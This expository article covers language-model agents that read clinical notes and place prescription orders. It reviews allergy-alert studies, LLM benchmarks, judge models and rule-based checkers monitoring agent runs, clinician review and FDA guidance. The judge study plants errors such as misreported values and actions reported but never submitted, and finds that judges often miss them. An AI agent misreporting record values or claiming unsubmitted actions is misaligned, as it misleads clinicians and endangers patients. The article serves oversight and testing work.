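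Only 9.7% of the Alabama alerts were for the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest were for related drugs. In 52% of all alerts, the patient had received the drug since the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues think software could safely suppress many of these alerts, but they did not check whether the earlier doses had caused a reaction.

Prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts for potentially life-threatening reactions, almost the same share as for milder ones. This suggests that many were dismissing alerts out of habit, so a high override rate doesn't prove that the alerts were wrong. An agent that adds 49 false warnings to 19 true ones may therefore fail to protect even the 19 patients whose warnings are true.

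### Language models that check prescriptions

Language models are fairly good at recognising when a text mentions a drug reaction. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a systematic review, cites a study in which GPT-4 did this with an F1 of 0.921. Deciding whether the reaction rules out a new prescription is harder, and three studies have tested parts of that task.

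RxEval has 1,547 multiple-choice questions based on the records of 584 patients at a Boston hospital. Each question gives the patient's history and recent results, then mixes the drugs the doctor ordered with five wrong ones. The wrong options would be reasonable if the patient's situation were slightly different, for example without a penicillin allergy. GPT-5 selected exactly the doctor's drugs in 48.7% of questions, the highest rate among the 16 models tested.

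Some of the errors involved contraindicated drugs. GPT-5.4 chose enoxaparin, a form of heparin, for a patient with a recorded heparin allergy. It also chose intravenous magnesium, which the kidneys clear, for a patient whose blood test indicated poor kidney function. Two smaller models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose a drug to which the patient had a recorded allergy in 137 of their 3,094 answers. When Chen and colleagues repeated the allergy list at the end of the prompt, the models corrected 117 of these.

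The models had therefore mostly overlooked the allergy rather than misunderstood it, and the fix is easy. But Chen and colleagues repeated the list only for questions that the models had got wrong, so the result doesn't show whether the reminder also makes them reject safe drugs. RxEval also treats the recorded allergies as correct, so a model that wrongly refused amoxicillin to a patient like the one in the invented note would score well.

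De Vito, Ferrucci and Angelakis tested that situation in *HELIOT* (2024). Their system gives GPT-4o the ingredients of the proposed drug and the patient's notes, and the model sorts the case into one of seven classes. One class is for patients who once reacted to a related drug but have since tolerated the proposed one, and the system raises no alert for them. In an evaluation published in 2025, the system classified all 355 such cases correctly, and its average F1 over the seven classes was 0.987.

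The number of alerts that interrupt the doctor fell from 959 to 455 in 1,000 cases. However, the 959 appears to be an assumption about how traditional software behaves, not a measurement. The notes were also synthetic, and De Vito and colleagues wrote them to fit the seven classes. Real notes are vaguer. Many don't describe the reaction, and a note that mentions a later course of the drug may not record how the patient tolerated it.

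*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss-120b on medication reviews using the real records of 277 patients in north-west England. An experienced clinician checked the model's findings. The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem and 12 of the 71 who did not, a specificity of 83.1%. But it identified every problem and proposed the right remedy, or correctly found no problem, in only 46.9% of patients.

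These figures depend on a sample in which three quarters of the patients had a problem. If only one patient in 50 had a problem, the same recall and specificity would produce about eight false flags for every true one. The clinician also saw the model's answer before judging each case, which probably made the clinician agree with it more often. When Normand and colleagues ran the model again on patients it had first cleared, it flagged them 37% of the time.

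Most of the failures came from misjudging the patient's situation, and only 25 of 178 were factual errors about medicine. In 42 cases, the model recommended an action when it should first have gathered more information, sometimes because it relied on old entries without checking whether they were still current. A frail 80-year-old woman had stopped four heart drugs nine months earlier, and the model recommended restarting all of them. It had only coded data, so it could not have read any doctor's note explaining why she stopped.

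## Checking an agent's reading before it acts

A hospital can make a language model's misreadings of notes easier to catch before they become orders, though it can't rule them out. Some checks run while the agent is handling a patient's case, and others are tests the hospital runs beforehand.

### Showing the status and its source

An agent that goes straight from the notes to an order leaves no record of how it read them for anyone to check. A hospital can require the agent to list each fact the order depends on, with the fact's assertion status and the sentence it came from. If the doctor in the invented note asked an agent to prescribe amoxicillin, the list might look like this.

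| Fact | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Possible | "Chest X-ray: possible early pneumonia." |
| Reaction to penicillin | Historical | "Rash with penicillin at age 6." |
| Reaction to amoxicillin | Absent | "Took amoxicillin two years ago, no reaction." |
| Kidney function, which affects the dose | Not mentioned | None found |

A simple program can confirm that each quoted sentence appears in the record, but not that the agent gave it the right status. The quotation should also include the date and any section heading, since without the heading a disease listed under "Family History" looks like the patient's own. If an earlier summary changed "possible early pneumonia" to "pneumonia", a quotation from that summary will pass the program's check despite the error.

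The hospital should decide in advance which facts each type of order needs, because models are poor at answering open questions about what is missing. When Fox and colleagues asked models to check consultation notes for omissions, the best ordinary design flagged 8.3% of incomplete notes and 6.5% of complete ones, so it barely distinguished them. A prompt that made the model list the facts from the consultation and look for each one in the note did much better, flagging 36.9% of incomplete notes and 6.2% of complete ones, but it still missed nearly two thirds of the incomplete notes.

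A quotation is also safer than the agent's own explanation. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which visual explanations did not stop biased AI advice from making clinicians less accurate. In another, written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the suggested diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. A quotation is quicker to check, so it may reduce this deference, but those experiments did not test quotations.

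### Defaults and the answer "unclear"

Most of the systems described earlier treat a mentioned item as present unless something indicates otherwise. This default is cautious for an allergy, because the software will then give a warning, but risky for a planned drug, because the software may then order it. An agent's default for each use should therefore depend on which error would do more harm.

Suppose that giving amoxicillin to an allergic patient does 50 times as much harm as withholding it from a patient who could have taken it. Asking the patient first costs a fifth as much as withholding it. If p is the chance that the patient is allergic, the expected harm of each choice is:

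- Give the drug: 50p
- Withhold it: 1 − p
- Ask first: 0.2

If the agent can only give or withhold the drug, it should withhold it whenever p is above about 2%. If it can also ask, it should ask whenever p is between 0.4% and 80%. These thresholds come from invented numbers, but when asking takes little effort and a mistake is serious, the agent should usually ask. This only works if the agent's instructions allow the answer "unclear".

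A model's own estimate of p may be unreliable. Ghafouri asked models for the probability that an action was unsafe, and many gave a high number while judging the action safe. Fixed rules for each type of fact are simpler. For example, an agent could always ask about an allergy with no recorded reaction. But if it asks too many questions, clinicians who already dismiss almost every allergy alert may start dismissing its questions too.

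### Can another model catch unsafe orders?

Some developers have a second model, called a judge, check the agent's work. In a November 2026 study, Ghafouri tested how well judges do this, using 193 correct runs from MedAgentBench, the simulated record system described earlier. Agents produced 137 of the runs, and the other 56 were scripted. Ghafouri made 416 copies with one error each, and six open models then judged the correct and faulty runs separately.

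The pairs make it possible to measure discrimination, which is how much more often a judge flags the faulty copy than the correct original. A judge that flags everything finds every error but has a discrimination of zero. The table shows averages across the six judges, all instructed to examine each step. Some planted errors changed the agent's final answer and others did not.

| What the judges saw | Correct runs flagged | Discrimination, answer unchanged | Discrimination, answer changed |
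|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | 54% | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Also the agent's tool calls | 39% | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Also the data from the record | 7% | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 6% | 0.81 | 0.59 |

Judges that saw only the final answer were useless. They became fairly reliable once they could compare the agent's actions with the record. Showing them the agent's reasoning did not help, and it made them worse at noticing values the agent had misreported. A judge checking assertion status should therefore read the original note, not just the agent's account of it.

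Ghafouri also tested a program that checks runs against fixed rules, such as the rule that the agent must look up the laboratory result before ordering. The next table gives the share of planted errors each method detected when the judges saw everything.

| Planted error | Number | Rule-based checker | Average judge | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
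| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Decision that contradicts a laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 78% | 85% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 70% | 49% | 35% |
| Action reported but never submitted | 60 | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
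| All errors | 416 | 71% | 84% | 87% |

None of these errors is a misread assertion status, and the records contain no free-text notes. The closest is probably the misreported value, which contradicts the record much as "pneumonia" contradicts "possible early pneumonia". Judges were worst at detecting misreported values. Ghafouri reviewed 40 "safe" verdicts and found nine in which the judge's explanation noted that the value contradicted the record. A judge might likewise note that "possible" was missing and still return a verdict of "safe", but nobody has run this experiment with status errors.

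As with allergy alerts, most warnings are false when errors are rare. Ghafouri calculates that only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct if 1% of runs were faulty, and 63% if 5% were. The judges were fairly small open models, so the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better.

### Running rules beside the model

The rule-based checker and the majority of judges together detected 97% of the planted errors. The dozen or so errors that both missed were all misreported values. For every other type of error, at least one of the two methods caught every case. Adding more judges helped much less. The six judges combined had a discrimination of about 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best single judge, because they tended to make the same mistakes. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on errors that clinicians and language models share, states more generally that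 a second reader improves safety only if it does not fail on the same cases for the same reasons.

A hospital could apply this to assertion status by running ConText on the sentences the agent relies on. ConText and a language model fail for partly different reasons. The rest of a note might lead a language model to overlook a "no", which can't happen to ConText. But ConText makes mistakes about scope that a language model would probably avoid. If the two disagree, the software should pause the order and ask a person.

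The benefit of checking the agent against ConText depends on how often both misread the same mention. Suppose that ConText misreads 10% of mentions. If its errors are independent of the agent's, the check exposes 90% of the agent's errors. If ConText also misreads half of the mentions that the agent misreads, the check may expose only half of them. Both could fail on a family history that has lost its heading, or on "patient does not know if she has a fever". They would also agree on any error that someone had copied into the note.

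Disagreements between the model and the rules can be too frequent to review. In Su and colleagues' test on US radiology reports, ConText's rules were wrong on about 23% of the terms, so even a perfect model would have set off a false alarm on each of those. A hospital would first have to adapt the rules to its own notes, then compare only the facts that an order depends on.

### How well clinicians catch errors

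Sending doubtful cases to a person helps only if that person notices the error. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. A summary by epocrates reports that 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts were sent unedited and that 75% of the physicians found the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply with an error.

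Wrong advice can also mislead experts who would have been right without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the mammograms. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Rating an image is a different task from checking a claim against a sentence, so the effect may not be the same for both.

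Human review has worked better elsewhere. *For the record*, a review article on AI note-taking, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an AI draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed them, and the least experienced left them in. An invented splint is probably easier to notice than a missing word such as "possible", and six physicians reviewing one error can't establish how often reviewers catch errors in general.

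These results suggest asking the reviewer a specific question instead of giving them a whole draft. For example, the agent could show this: "The note reads 'Mother had facial swelling on lisinopril.' The agent treats the swelling as the patient's own. Is that right?" The reviewer can answer in a few seconds. In one simulation that *For the record* cites, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note.

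### US guidance on showing the basis

US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Among other conditions, the software must support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it, and let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

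FDA recommends that software meet the second condition by showing relevant patient information and identifying what is unknown, such as missing or corrupted data. It also advises developers to put the most important information first to avoid overloading the reader. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. FDA's examples of software that can qualify include drug allergy warnings.

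A list of facts with their statuses and source sentences would fit these recommendations well. But the guidance is not binding, and software that meets its conditions can still misread the record. An agent that places orders without a clinician's review would presumably not qualify for the exemption.

The FDA has not yet issued guidance specifically on generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper that sorts software by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). The FDA also asked for comments on agents. It planned to draft guidance on generative AI over the following year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

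### Testing with paired notes

Before using an agent, a hospital can test it by writing pairs of notes that differ only in the status of one mention and checking whether the agent's action changes when it should. The table shows some pairs based on the invented note. In the third pair, the latest potassium result is 3.3.

| First version | Second version | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| "Mother had facial swelling on lisinopril" | "Had facial swelling on lisinopril" | The agent stops recommending lisinopril |
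| "Took amoxicillin two years ago, no reaction" | "Took amoxicillin two years ago, had hives" | The agent stops recommending amoxicillin |
| "If it falls below 3.5, give potassium chloride" | "It fell below 3.5, gave potassium chloride" | The agent does not order the same dose again |
| "Denies chest pain" | "No chest pain" | Nothing changes |

The last pair is a control. An agent that changes its action there is reacting to the wording and not to the status.

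The agent should pass a pair only if it acts correctly on both versions. An agent that never recommends lisinopril would get one of the two notes in the first pair right without reading whose reaction it was. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) warns of the same problem in error detection, where a model can get a high overall score by always answering "error" or always answering "no error". The same model can lean towards one answer in one language and the opposite answer in another.

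Writing good pairs from real notes is difficult because notes often repeat facts. Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts they examined appeared in more than one place. When they tried to remove a fact completely, 44% of the attempts failed, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally. Someone who changes "Mother had" to "Had" must also change any later mention of the mother's reaction, or the note will contradict itself. Agents also vary from one attempt to the next, so each version of a note needs several runs.

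### Errors by class and severity

A single accuracy figure can hide the errors that matter most. MedGemma, the one judge in Ghafouri's study with medical training, detected 78% of all planted errors but missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, all of which the other five judges caught. Similarly, *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) reports that unsupported tentative diagnoses in AI-written notes passed into later summaries, and standard measures did not detect them.

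Test results should therefore include a table comparing true statuses with the agent's labels, like the one for MITRE's system. The table shows the direction of each error, which matters because most of that system's errors were statuses wrongly labelled "present". Each error also needs a severity grade based on the agent's job. Attributing the mother's facial swelling to the patient may do little harm in a count of respiratory symptoms, but it could prevent the patient from getting a useful heart drug.

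Graders need written rules for severity. When two models graded the same details for Fox and colleagues without such rules, their kappa was only 0.18. With written rules, two graders reached 0.66. Ghafouri's severity levels also follow written rules, but no clinician has reviewed them.

### How many cases to test

Reporting by class requires enough cases in every class. If a system misreads a share p of the mentions with a certain status, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. For an error rate of 1%:

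0.99^299 = 0.0495

If a system makes no errors in 299 cases, a hospital can claim with 95% confidence that the system's error rate is below 1%, because a system with an error rate of 1% or more would have less than a 5% chance of getting them all right. If the system makes one error, the hospital would need 473 cases to support the same claim.

Even a system with a true error rate of 0.5% would have only a 22% chance of passing this test by getting all 300 cases right. But an error rate just under 1% would still put errors in about one report in six if each report had 18 mentions and the errors were independent.

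If mentions are sampled at random, people have to label a very large number of them to test a rare status. The table shows estimates of how many they would have to label to collect 300 of each status, based on the 18,550 mentions in the i2b2 test notes.

| Status | Mentions in the i2b2 test notes | Random mentions needed for 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 13,025 | 430 |
| Absent | 3,609 | 1,540 |
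| Possible | 883 | 6,300 |
| Hypothetical | 717 | 7,800 |
| Conditional | 171 | 32,500 |
| Someone else's | 145 | 38,400 |

The i2b2 notes contain about 39 mentions each, so 32,500 mentions would fill roughly 840 notes.

Sampling by class takes less labeling. The hospital searches its records for likely examples of each status, such as sentences with "mother" or "on exertion", and people label these until they have 300 of each. That makes 1,800 test cases for the six statuses, plus the candidates that turn out to have a different status. The cases should come from different patients where possible, because mentions in the same note are not independent.

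A search for known cues will mostly find easy examples. It would probably miss conditional mentions with unlisted wording, as MITRE's system did, so the hospital should also label a random sample of mentions the search did not select.

The hospital also has to weight the results, because mentions labeled "present" make up most of those in the i2b2 notes but would be only a sixth of this sample. To get an overall error rate, it multiplies each status's error rate by that status's share of all mentions and adds the products. It has to correct precision for those shares too.

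### Local notes and repeated tests

The test cases should come from the hospital's own notes, because programs often lose accuracy on new text, as Wu and colleagues found. A checker's settings may also fail on new text. When Fox and colleagues applied their checkers to real notes from commercial scribes, none of the thresholds they had chosen on their test collection still worked as intended.

A good result also applies only to the version the hospital tested. A company that sells an agent may build it on another company's language model, which can change without the hospital knowing. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA expects device makers to evaluate the finished product and not just the underlying model, and has asked how they could detect model updates, for example through contracts or technical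 controls. Lenz adds that the discussion paper suggests testing periodically and having clinicians review samples, since performance can drift even without a deliberate change.

After a model update, the hospital can rerun its existing test cases and compare the results. After a change to a note template, it needs new cases, because the old notes do not contain the new headings or checkboxes. Even a small change could matter. MITRE's system found most relatives' illnesses under the heading "Family History", so it might have missed them if that section had been renamed.

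A test set becomes less informative with repeated use, because developers start to adjust the agent to its cases. Fox and colleagues saw this when a program that rewrites prompts improved one checker by 5.2 percentage points on the notes used to choose between versions, but the new prompt was 2.3 points worse than the original on notes the program had not used. A hospital should therefore keep some of its labelled notes away from the developers and use them only for the final decision.
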